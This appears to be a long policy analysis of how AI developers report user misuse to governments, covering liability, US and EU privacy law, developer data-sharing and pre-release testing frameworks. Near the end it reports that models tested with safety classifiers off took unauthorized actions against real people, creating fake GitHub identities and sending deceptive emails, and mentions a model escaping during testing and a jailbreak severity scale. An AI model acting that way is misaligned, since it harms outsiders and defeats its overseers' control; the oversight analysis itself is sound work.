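A developer will be reluctant to name anyone who can sue it for doing so. US law protects banks from customers' lawsuits over suspicious activity reports and gives online companies similar protection for child-abuse reports. Article 18 contains no such protection. CISA can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure, which helps a company worried about its reputation but not one worried that the user it named will sue.

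If developers are protected from liability for mistaken reports, the people they report bear the harm. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos. The company closed his account and reported him, and police obtained his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that the father had committed no crime but could not reach him, because he had lost his email and phone number along with the account. Google still refused to restore it, as The New York Times reported in 2022.

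Legal protection should therefore depend on good faith and on the developer's willingness to correct its mistakes. If the recipient clears someone, the developer should have to review the ban and tell anyone else it warned that the person has been cleared. This would discourage a few reports, but mostly ones a developer would not want to defend.

Keeping a misuse report secret is harder for an AI developer than for a bank. A bank must not tell a customer that it has reported them, because the customer might destroy evidence or flee. An AI developer usually bans the account, and a criminal who is suddenly banned learns nearly as much as if the developer had told them about the report. Leaving the account open would keep the report secret, but the developer would then be helping with a crime it knew about, unless it quietly weakened the model's answers.

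The best compromise is probably for the developer to ban the user first in most cases and keep the report secret for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, which the recipient could extend for a stated reason. The developer would then tell the user about the report. Permanent secrecy suits investigators, but it gives an innocent person no chance to explain.

Recipients tell companies very little. Banks told GAO (2024) that they wanted more updates on priority threats and more tips on writing useful reports. The IRS has since announced a program, CI-FIRST, to tell banks what helps its investigators most. NCMEC warns companies whose reports consistently lack substance, and it saw significant improvements from Amazon's AI services and X.AI in early 2026. It had also named both publicly, and the embarrassment may have contributed as much to the improvements as its advice did.

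The recipient of an AI misuse report could reply with one of four answers: "useful", "no action", "mistaken" or "missing information". Replying would take an official a minute, and a developer could fix its classifier if it learned that most of its reports on some subject were mistaken.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's investigators discover that four accounts belong to one extortion group. The group has used the company's coding model to break into businesses, pick out valuable files and write ransom notes. The conversations mention eleven victims. The group appears to have access to three of the victims' networks now, and one ransom is due in two days.

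| Field | Urgent version, within 24 hours | Full version, about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | An investigator who can answer the phone at night | The same person, and the date when the developer will delete its records |
| Summary | "Extortion group active in three networks; one ransom due Thursday" | Timeline from first login to ban |
| Evidence | What staff have confirmed, and what rests only on the model's own output | The same for every claim, with the reasons for ruling out an authorized security test |
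| Victims | The three at immediate risk | All eleven, and who has warned each one |
| Suspects | Account names, login addresses, and whether the accounts may be stolen | Payment records, links between the accounts, and other services the group used |
| Technical traces | Server addresses and malicious files that victims can search for today | Methods in MITRE ATT&CK terms |
| The model's part | Model name, and whether it is acting with little human direction | Tasks it completed or refused, key prompts, and any jailbreak |
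| Response | Whether the accounts are still open, and why | Bans, changes to safeguards, and whether the group came back |
| Request | "Warn these three companies today" | Answers on which details were useful or wrong |

The urgent version of a misuse report fits on a page. The evidence field is the most important, because a victim may shut down a factory or a hospital system based on it. The suspect field has to allow for the possibility that an account was stolen. Otherwise, police could go to the home of the account's owner, who is also a victim.

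No recipient needs the whole report:

| Recipient | Needs | Does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Suspects, payment records, victims, and evidence the developer has preserved | Classifier settings |
| Cyber agency (CISA) | Victims, technical traces and methods | Suspects' payment records, or conversations unrelated to the attack |
| AI regulator | The model's part, the failed safeguard, the scale of the harm and the fix | Names of suspects or victims |
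| Other developers | Technical traces, signs that identify the accounts, and the jailbreak | Victims' names, or full conversations |

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU code requires reports to cover the timeline, harm, affected parties, chain of events, model involvement, corrective actions and root cause. An AI regulator could work well from that list, but police could not because it does not include the attacker's identity.

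CAISI would fit the third row. If Anthropic sent everything there under the June promise, CISA might have to wait for server addresses it could use the same day. If the group was exploiting an unpatched software flaw, details of the flaw would belong with the vulnerability clearinghouse under the June 2 executive order.

### Sharing between developers

After a ban, the extortion group's obvious next step is to open an account with another developer. The main existing channel for warning that developer is the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and any threats it covers must involve "unauthorized access or manipulation" of frontier models.

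The group's jailbreak would count as a vulnerability, which members can share. It is less clear that they can share information about the group itself, because people who pay for accounts and use them for crime may not have gained unauthorized access to anything. Under a narrow reading, Anthropic could tell OpenAI how the attack worked but not who was behind it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, which it did not list as a signatory, systematically shared such information with other companies.

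Banks have a broader arrangement under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets registered institutions share information with each other to identify money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 had registered in fiscal 2025, and about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned the arrangement. That share is small, but a single bank would miss criminals who spread their work across several. AI developers have the same difficulty with users who divide a project among several models. A similar rule could let developers combine their information and send one joint report.

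NCMEC's list of digital fingerprints offers another model. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million of them with 78 companies, which can check for known images without sending each other the images. Its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its fingerprint. Developers could similarly exchange coded versions of email addresses or payment details from accounts they had banned for serious misuse.

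A mistake on such a list would do more damage than a mistaken ban, because it could shut an innocent person out of every major model at once. A match should therefore prompt another developer to investigate the account rather than close it automatically. Entries would also need an expiry date, because abuse images stay illegal but a stolen email address goes back to its owner and criminals abandon servers within weeks.

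## What may developers tell governments about their users?

A full misuse report contains names, login addresses and parts of private conversations. US law generally bars a company from voluntarily giving this material to the government, and its exceptions fit a planned murder much better than a hacking campaign. EU law makes it even harder to send the material to the US government. Anthropic's June promise to report "any malicious activity" does not exempt it from these laws.

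### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect email and other data that people leave with companies. It covers "electronic communication services," which let people send and receive messages, and "remote computing services," which store or process data for customers. Under the section reproduced by FindLaw, a company offering either service to the public may not knowingly disclose the contents of customers' communications to anyone unless an exception applies. It may give records about a customer, such as a name or login address, to anyone except a government body, so Anthropic can send a banned user's email address to OpenAI more freely than to the FBI.

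The 1986 Act probably covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026) points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries as "contents," so prompts and answers should count too. Lawyers on a panel summarized by Perkins Coie agreed that many chatbots probably fall under both parts of the Act.

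The federal government seems to agree. In 2025, a Homeland Security agent was trying to identify a suspect who had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The agent got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user, and the application cited the Act. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the citation from a template for email warrants.

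A developer that trains new models on its users' chats could argue that the part of the ban for remote computing services does not cover it. That part protects only data that a company holds solely to store or process it, and it does not apply if the company is allowed to access the contents to provide other services. Relying on this argument would be risky because the ban for communication services has no such condition.

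Coverage also has a drawback for users. Pervaiz (2026) notes that the Act's definitions of the two services also shape Section 702, the foreign-intelligence surveillance law, and the CLOUD Act, which governs cross-border access to data. If chatbots count as communication services, users get the Act's privacy protection, but the government may also gain other ways to order developers to hand over data.

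If the Act applies, a developer needs an exception for each report:

| Exception | What it allows | Which misuse it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Contents and records to a government body, if the company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | A planned shooting, or an attack on a hospital's systems |
| Protecting the provider | Disclosure "necessarily incident" to protecting the company's own rights or property | Illicit distillation and stolen API keys; doubtful if the only victims are outsiders |
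| Consent | Whatever the user has agreed to | Depends on whether accepting the terms of service is enough |
| Accidental discovery | Contents to the police, if the company found them inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime | Probably nothing that a safety classifier found, since the company was looking for it |
| Child-abuse report | Contents and records to NCMEC | Child sexual abuse only |
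| Legal process | What a warrant or other valid order requires | Any, if investigators can meet the legal standard |

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, nobody's life was obviously at risk, so Anthropic would have needed consent or the exception for protecting itself to send the transcripts to the FBI. It could argue that hackers who break its rules and use its computers for crime violate its rights, but banning the accounts already protects the company, and it is hard to see why protecting it would also require sending the transcripts. Consent is a better argument if the terms plainly tell users that the company reports crimes to the authorities. It would be a much weaker argument if the terms only mentioned sharing data "where appropriate".

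### The law on cyber-threat sharing

For hacking, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 closes much of this gap. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. It applies despite other laws, but a company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. A developer could send the addresses of an attacker's servers, malicious files and probably the prompts used to create those files, but would have to leave out the attacker's questions about a divorce.

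This protection is close to expiring. The law lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The latest renewal runs until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In early November, banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend the law through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

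Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal of the law. He wants an amendment that would bar the government from pressuring online platforms into restricting speech. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. He thinks the law's definitions could already cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add distillation attacks. The law covers only cyber threats, so even a permanent version would not help with a planned shooting or dangerous biological research.

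### When a private search becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment usually requires the government to get a warrant before it searches something private. It does not bind companies, so Google can scan files on its own servers and volunteer what it finds. Under the private-search doctrine, police may then look at what the company has already looked at, but they need a warrant to search further.

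Courts have worked out what "further" means mostly in child-abuse cases. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and the company reported them without anyone opening them. A police investigator opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to get one. The appeals court vacated the conviction because the investigator had learned more than Google's report contained and had viewed attachments that no Google employee had opened.

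Other courts are split. The Fourth Circuit sided with *Wilson* in *United States v. Lowers* in March 2026, as a New York-based appeals court had in 2024, but two other federal appeals courts let police open files that software has matched. According to Lexipol, the Wisconsin Supreme Court also let officers watch a video that only Snapchat's software had flagged.

The police have a weaker case for reading a flagged chatbot conversation without a warrant than for opening a matched abuse image. Somebody at the company has probably seen the same image before, but a safety classifier only predicts that a conversation is harmful, and nobody has read the text. Even a court that lets police open the image without a warrant might require one for the conversation.

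A national clearinghouse for AI misuse would probably not avoid the problem. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to an email, and an analyst at NCMEC opened the email and viewed all four. NCMEC is a private corporation, but the court held that it was a government body, or at least the government's agent, because Congress had given it police powers that no other private organization has. Because the analyst had examined more than AOL had, the search needed a warrant or some other justification. Staff at an AI clearinghouse could probably safely read only what the developer's staff had already read.

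All of this assumes that users have a constitutional right to privacy in data they give to a company. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that bank customers have no such right in their bank's records, which is largely why banks can report customers without a constitutional dispute. But on June 29, 2026, the day before Lutnick signed his letter, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had searched a man by obtaining about two hours of his location data from Google, although he had opted in to the tracking. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on applying the 1976 rule to digital information. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), published in May, found no federal ruling on chatbot histories. Courts seem likely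 to extend *Chatrie* to these histories, given how much people confide in chatbots, and that would make the bank system a poor legal model for AI misuse reports.

### Does a promise to "proactively detect" count as compulsion?

A company's search can also count as a government search if officials do enough to bring it about. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railroads to drug-test workers in some cases and allowed them to do so in others. It held that even the optional tests were government searches, because the rules removed legal obstacles to testing, barred railroads from bargaining away their right to test, and made clear that the government wanted the results.

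Congress's child-abuse law requires companies to report abuse but not to search for it. The Ninth Circuit relied on this distinction in *United States v. Carsten Rosenow* (2022). Yahoo had investigated a network selling child abuse from the Philippines and met the FBI several times about it. Facebook had searched an account automatically after an FBI subpoena mentioned child safety. The court held that neither company had acted for the government: "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching." Both companies also had their own business reasons to search, such as protecting their brands.

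Spencer Fane describes Anthropic's promise as a commitment to proactively detect and address "security risks." Anthropic can keep that promise without searching anyone's conversations if the phrase means flaws in the models and their safeguards. If it instead means attackers among the users, the promise is much closer to mandated searching than anything in the child-abuse law.

A defense lawyer would have considerable evidence for arguing that Anthropic searched for misuse on the government's behalf. Lutnick could bring back the export controls if Anthropic broke its promise, and he recorded that Anthropic would share what it found. CAISI had also tested Anthropic's new classifier. But Anthropic was searching for misuse long before June, under its own rules and for commercial reasons.

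In the Ninth Circuit, an independent motive like that is usually enough, even if the company also wants to help the police. Wanting to prevent crime does not by itself count as an independent motive. The Tenth Circuit gives private motives less weight. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, pointed out that the railroads in *Skinner* also had economic reasons for testing.

Anthropic's routine monitoring would probably still count as a private search. A search that began only because an official supplied a name or a topic would be much more vulnerable to being treated as a government search. Monitoring would also be much more vulnerable if the government forbade developers to offer zero data retention, because that rule would resemble the ban on bargaining away drug tests.

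If a court found that Anthropic had searched on the government's behalf, the usual consequence would be that prosecutors might lose evidence. Anthropic could still ban the user and warn the victims. In *Lowers*, the court found a violation but still admitted the evidence, because the evidence had surfaced months later through a long chain of other events. Foreign hackers would rarely benefit, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a foreigner's property abroad, and lower courts have read that ruling broadly. The cases most at risk are therefore ordinary prosecutions of people in the United States, such as that of an extortionist in Ohio.

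The same distinction makes it hard to write a law that stops developers from choosing not to look for misuse. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a duty to report serious online threats, with US child-protection law as a possible model. In The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), Yahoo's security chief, Zadig, warned that companies forced to do police work might become "de facto government agents," which could make their current investigations unconstitutional. *Rosenow* shows that this warning goes too far if the law only requires companies to report what they have already found. But to stop companies from searching less, the law would also need to set a minimum amount of searching, which would be a mandated search.

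A search required by the government can still be lawful if it is reasonable. The Supreme Court upheld the drug tests in *Skinner* because they served railroad safety. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it rejected a public hospital's drug tests of pregnant patients because the hospital had designed the program with the police and used the threat of arrest. A law that made developers review conversations to block attacks and repair safeguards would be more likely to be upheld than one meant mainly to give the police suspects.

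### A European user and an American agency

Suppose a man in Germany, whose contract is with a developer's Irish subsidiary, uses a model to probe the control systems of an American water utility. Staff in California confirm the attack and want to send his name and conversations to the US government.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the developer needs a lawful basis for that disclosure. It can't rely on a legal obligation, because the obligation has to come from EU law or the law of a member state, and neither an American statute nor the June 30 letter qualifies. If the user were about to poison the water, the developer could rely on the need to protect someone's life. Otherwise it would have to show a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the user's privacy. The regulation's preamble supports using this basis to report possible crimes in individual cases. But in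 a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that sharing information with the police to fight crime is not, in principle, a legitimate interest of a commercial company. A developer could probably still use legitimate interest to defend an occasional report about a serious attack, but a steady flow of reports would be much harder to defend.

The developer then needs a legal ground for sending the data outside the EU. Companies have established ways to move data from an Irish subsidiary to an American parent, but giving it to a US agency is a further step. The GDPR has an exception for important public interests that EU or national law recognizes. Another exception allows occasional transfers for "compelling legitimate interests," but the developer has to tell both the data protection authority and the user, and telling the man in Germany would give him time to destroy his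 laptop.

The safest course is to split the report. The developer would give German police the user's name and conversations, and give the utility and CISA the technical traces they need to stop the attack, with as little personal data as possible. Even a login address can be personal data in the EU. American investigators could then ask Germany for the rest through legal assistance treaties, though this is slow.

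If a developer has promised to report "any malicious activity" to the US government, officials there might be unhappy to learn that the German police knew more than they did. In theory, the developer could be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue under the GDPR for keeping this promise, or face US export controls for breaking it.

### Canada

Canada's private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, is more permissive. A company may give a user's information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime, including one that someone is about to commit. It may also give the information to anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security, but it must then tell the user in writing without delay.

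American law may be the bigger obstacle to warning Canadian police. The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception allows disclosure to a "governmental entity," which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. Read literally, the Act lets OpenAI give the RCMP a user's name but not the conversation, because a foreign police force counts as "any person other than a governmental entity." To share the conversation, OpenAI would need the user's consent or another exception, or it could send the conversation to the FBI and ask it to pass the warning on. These steps could take valuable time, despite the direct contacts with Canadian police that OpenAI promised after Tumbler Ridge. Congress could solve the problem by adding foreign police to the emergency exception.

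Canadians also disagree about whether companies should have this role. Sharon Polsky, who heads the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked in BetaKit how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state."

### Deleted records, confidential work and people who need help

Police may not act on a report until after the developer has deleted the evidence. In *Lowers*, a Virginia sheriff's office left Google's report unread for about half a year. By the time the FBI sought a warrant for Rosenow's Yahoo account, prosecutors thought the evidence was too old. If Anthropic had deleted the conversations after 30 days, police would have had nothing left to request. The child-abuse law solves this by treating NCMEC's confirmation of a report as a government request to preserve the evidence. A law on AI misuse should do the same, even though it would mean keeping some innocent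 people's conversations for longer.

A developer keeps no transcripts for customers with zero data retention, so it would have none to preserve if it reported one of them. Heavy demands for data could make such arrangements more common. Pfefferkorn writes that warrants for the location of every phone near a crime grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply.

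Professionals have a particular reason to want no records of their chats. TechSpot notes that chats generally lack the legal confidentiality of a conversation with a lawyer, doctor or therapist, and Best Lawyers reports that a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that one defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged. Colorado Lawyer argues that the Stored Communications Act probably stops the other side in a civil lawsuit from getting chats directly from the developer. The other side can still demand them from the user.

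Mistakenly reporting a security tester would be especially harmful because it would give the government a list of unfixed weaknesses in a client's network. Developers could avoid many of these mistakes by asking the business customer whether it had authorized the work, unless the customer was itself a suspect.

There is little direct evidence on whether monitoring chatbots also stops people from seeking help. The closest evidence comes from therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states that adopted different rules on when therapists must warn potential victims, and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The effect is surprisingly large given how few killers are likely to be in therapy, so it needs confirmation. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon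 Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly after the 2013 revelations about US surveillance. People seem to change what they look up when they think the government is watching, but neither study shows what suicidal teenagers would do if their conversations with ChatGPT might be reported to the police.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

Developers could leave users' identities out of most reports, since CAISI does not need them to study a jailbreak. But police could not arrest anyone based on a report that describes only the method.

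A report that omits names may also fail to keep users anonymous. In the Sherlock Holmes case, investigators knew two of the suspect's prompts and used them to find the account. If a developer's report quotes a distinctive prompt, investigators could use it to find the user's account, or demand a list of everyone who typed it. *Chatrie* left open whether a warrant for everyone who fits a description can be valid. Reports without names should therefore describe prompts rather than quote them.

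When the police need a name, they could get a court order while the developer preserves the records. OpenAI already requires a warrant or its equivalent when the authorities ask for a user's conversations. The main drawback is delay, but the emergency exception covers the cases in which hours matter most. Police can also adapt, as the San Diego task force in *Wilson* did. It now gets a warrant before opening files that nobody at the company has viewed. A harder problem is that a report without names may contain too little evidence to justify a warrant, so the developer would have to explain how its staff confirmed the misuse.

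Human review before disclosure prevents many false reports, but under the private-search doctrine, the more an employee reads, the more the police may read without a warrant. In *Lowers*, Google's staff opened 31 of 156 files, and NCMEC's analyst opened the same 31. A reviewer who reads a user's entire history to be fair to them could open all of it to a warrantless police search. Reviewers should read as much as they need to judge the case and send only the parts that support the report.

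Telling users about a report after a delay, such as 90 days, eventually warns the guilty as well as the innocent, which matters in espionage cases that last for years. The delay can also conflict with national law, since Canada's PIPEDA requires prompt notice after an emergency disclosure.

Software can also study conversations in bulk. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses Claude to summarize conversations, groups similar ones and shows analysts descriptions of the groups with private details removed. This works well for trends such as a new kind of fraud. But to protect privacy, Clio hides groups that are too small, so it could miss a team of four people building a weapon.

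Published counts, which Geist wants from companies every year, reveal the least about individuals, but they don't show whether the reports were justified. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck) cites OpenAI figures showing that the company disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Those figures don't cover information that a company gives governments without being asked.

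The Stored Communications Act requires the attorney general to tell two congressional committees each year how many accounts companies voluntarily disclosed to the Justice Department in emergencies, and to summarize the reasons for disclosure in cases that closed without charges. If Anthropic sent the Commerce Department a report under its June promise, that count would not include it.

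## What does contributing to release standards involve?

In the June 30 letter, Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic would work "diligently" with the government on standards for its models. That work will mainly take place through a testing system that President Trump ordered on June 2, 2026. Officials finished the system's rules by August 1, after three companies had commented on a draft, but have not made them public. Anthropic is also working with other companies on a scale for grading jailbreaks and has published an outline of it.

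### The June 2 executive order

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about computer security, but Section 3 covers the release of AI models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models reach that level, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning why.

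The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days.

The classified tests measure how well a model can hack, but the order sets no required level for the safeguards that stop users from hacking with the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably get the same score, because they differ only in their safeguards. The order therefore determines which models the government should look at, but not what would make one fit for release. It also leaves out other dangers, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

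A separate part of the order directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps distribute patches. Anthropic has promised to take part. If Claude finds a flaw in a widely used program, the clearinghouse is a sensible place to report it, but its mandate does not include reports about dangerous users.

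According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI," a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. The signed order rejects that approach. Nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limit applies only to Section 3, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two models off the market.

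Companies had already influenced the order. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. By the end of June, both Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with the secretary, Howard Lutnick, over who could use their models.

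### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to make its GPT-5.6 models widely available in late June. The White House's cyber and science-policy offices asked it to stagger the release. Lutnick then called chief executive Sam Altman to warn him not to launch publicly without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. On June 26, OpenAI released the most powerful of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners. The government had approved each partner, The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported.

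OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request, but that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Altman made a narrower objection in a post on X, quoted by the marketing blog SmarterX. He called a required preview for extended red teaming, in which experts look for a model's weaknesses, "not a bad idea," but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

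Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models publicly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) quotes Altman describing a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios described the two sides as negotiating access case by case, which suggests the models had no fixed standard to meet.

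Altman was right to separate testing from choosing customers. A test gives officials information about the model, and two weeks is a tolerable delay. If officials chose the customers, they would decide which businesses get a powerful tool before their competitors, and they could use that power to reward friends. The government has a legitimate interest in which customers get access, because one with ties to a foreign intelligence service could pass its access on. It could protect that interest by publishing criteria and objecting to particular customers.

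The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. Currently, a hospital network or a power company has no way to find out whether it qualifies.

### The August framework

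Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the voluntary framework before the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials presented the finished text to a larger group. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies also attended. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that even the companies in the room were essentially relying on memory.

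People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks." One source told Axios that the government in effect expects companies to know when they are making such a model. It is unclear how this description fits with the order's classified threshold, which concerns only hacking.

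During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's employees have limited access. Limiting their access could be a significant sacrifice, because developers use their newest models for programming and research. The restrictions could also reduce the risk of an accident inside the company before release. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. Testing a late version shows more accurately what the public will get but leaves little time to fix a serious problem.

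The framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release, such as the Hugging Face breach. A developer could therefore take part in every step of the review without telling the public that a model had escaped during testing.

The framework excludes open-weight models for now, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might add them. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A voluntary American review does depend on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, but that does not explain why the framework leaves out American open-weight developers such as Nvidia. Testing before release matters more for open-weight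 models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Smaller companies disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. Some expect fewer regulatory obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Both groups could be right, since a developer might release a model sooner and still lose the banks and hospitals that want official reassurance.

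A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. On September 9, 28 organizations from across the political spectrum asked the president to release the framework (Rocco, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*). The White House had still not released it the next day (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and no official text appears to have been published since. Later that month, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a separate pact covering internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

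### CAISI's testing agreements

The government was already testing models before the order, under agreements between CAISI and individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Both companies later renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI plans, according to *Major AI Firms Commit to US Government Pre-Release Model Testing*.

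On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let government evaluators test their models for national security risks before release, including in classified environments (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Demystify, a news summary, reports that the agreements also cover testing after release and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

CAISI gives developers technical feedback, but under the June order the NSA director decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department is only consulted. Good results at CAISI therefore don't protect a company from the rest of the government. Commerce's own testing of Fable had raised no significant concerns, yet the department imposed export controls three days after the launch.

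### What a developer can offer

Developers can contribute much more than a model to test. Some of the examples below come from Anthropic's June 30 commitments, and others from what companies did for particular releases. OpenAI has also proposed rules for a federal framework. Khan (2026) examined that proposal provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

| Contribution | Example | Value and drawback |
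|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Google gave the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before its July release | Officials can find dangers before the public can exploit them, but only if the version they test is close to the final one |
| Safeguards to test | Anthropic will provide a model's safeguards along with the model | Officials can compare what the model can do with what users can get it to do |
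| Staff | OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington during the GPT-5.6 tests | Evaluators get quick answers, but may come to depend on the company's explanations |
| Computing power | Anthropic promised a "significant" allocation for government testing | Larger tests become affordable, but the company could withdraw the resource |
| Evaluations and tools | Anthropic promised tests that the government can apply to every developer | The government saves time, but the tests may reflect what the author's own models do well |
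| Threat data | Anthropic will share its threat reports before publication | Tests can copy what real attackers do, but the company chooses the cases |
| Draft text | Three companies commented on the August framework | Officials learn which rules would not work, but companies can also weaken rules that would |

Giving officials access to models and safeguards is the most useful contribution, because they can run their own tests and reach their own conclusions. They have to rely more on a company's judgment when they use its threat data or rules it has drafted.

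A release standard should also include rules for testing. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access in July and turned off key cyber safety classifiers. Nolan reports that the models then took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring. Evaluators often need to remove safeguards to see what a model can do, so a developer that provides a model for such tests should help them contain it.

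### A scale for jailbreaks

Since the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic has started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. Two of the four proposed criteria, capability gain and breadth, measure what an attacker obtains. The other two, ease of weaponization and discoverability, measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

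Anthropic did not publish scores for the June jailbreak. The table applies its criteria to the public evidence.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Evidence on the June jailbreak | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It speeds up even experts well beyond what existing tools allow | Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration | Low |
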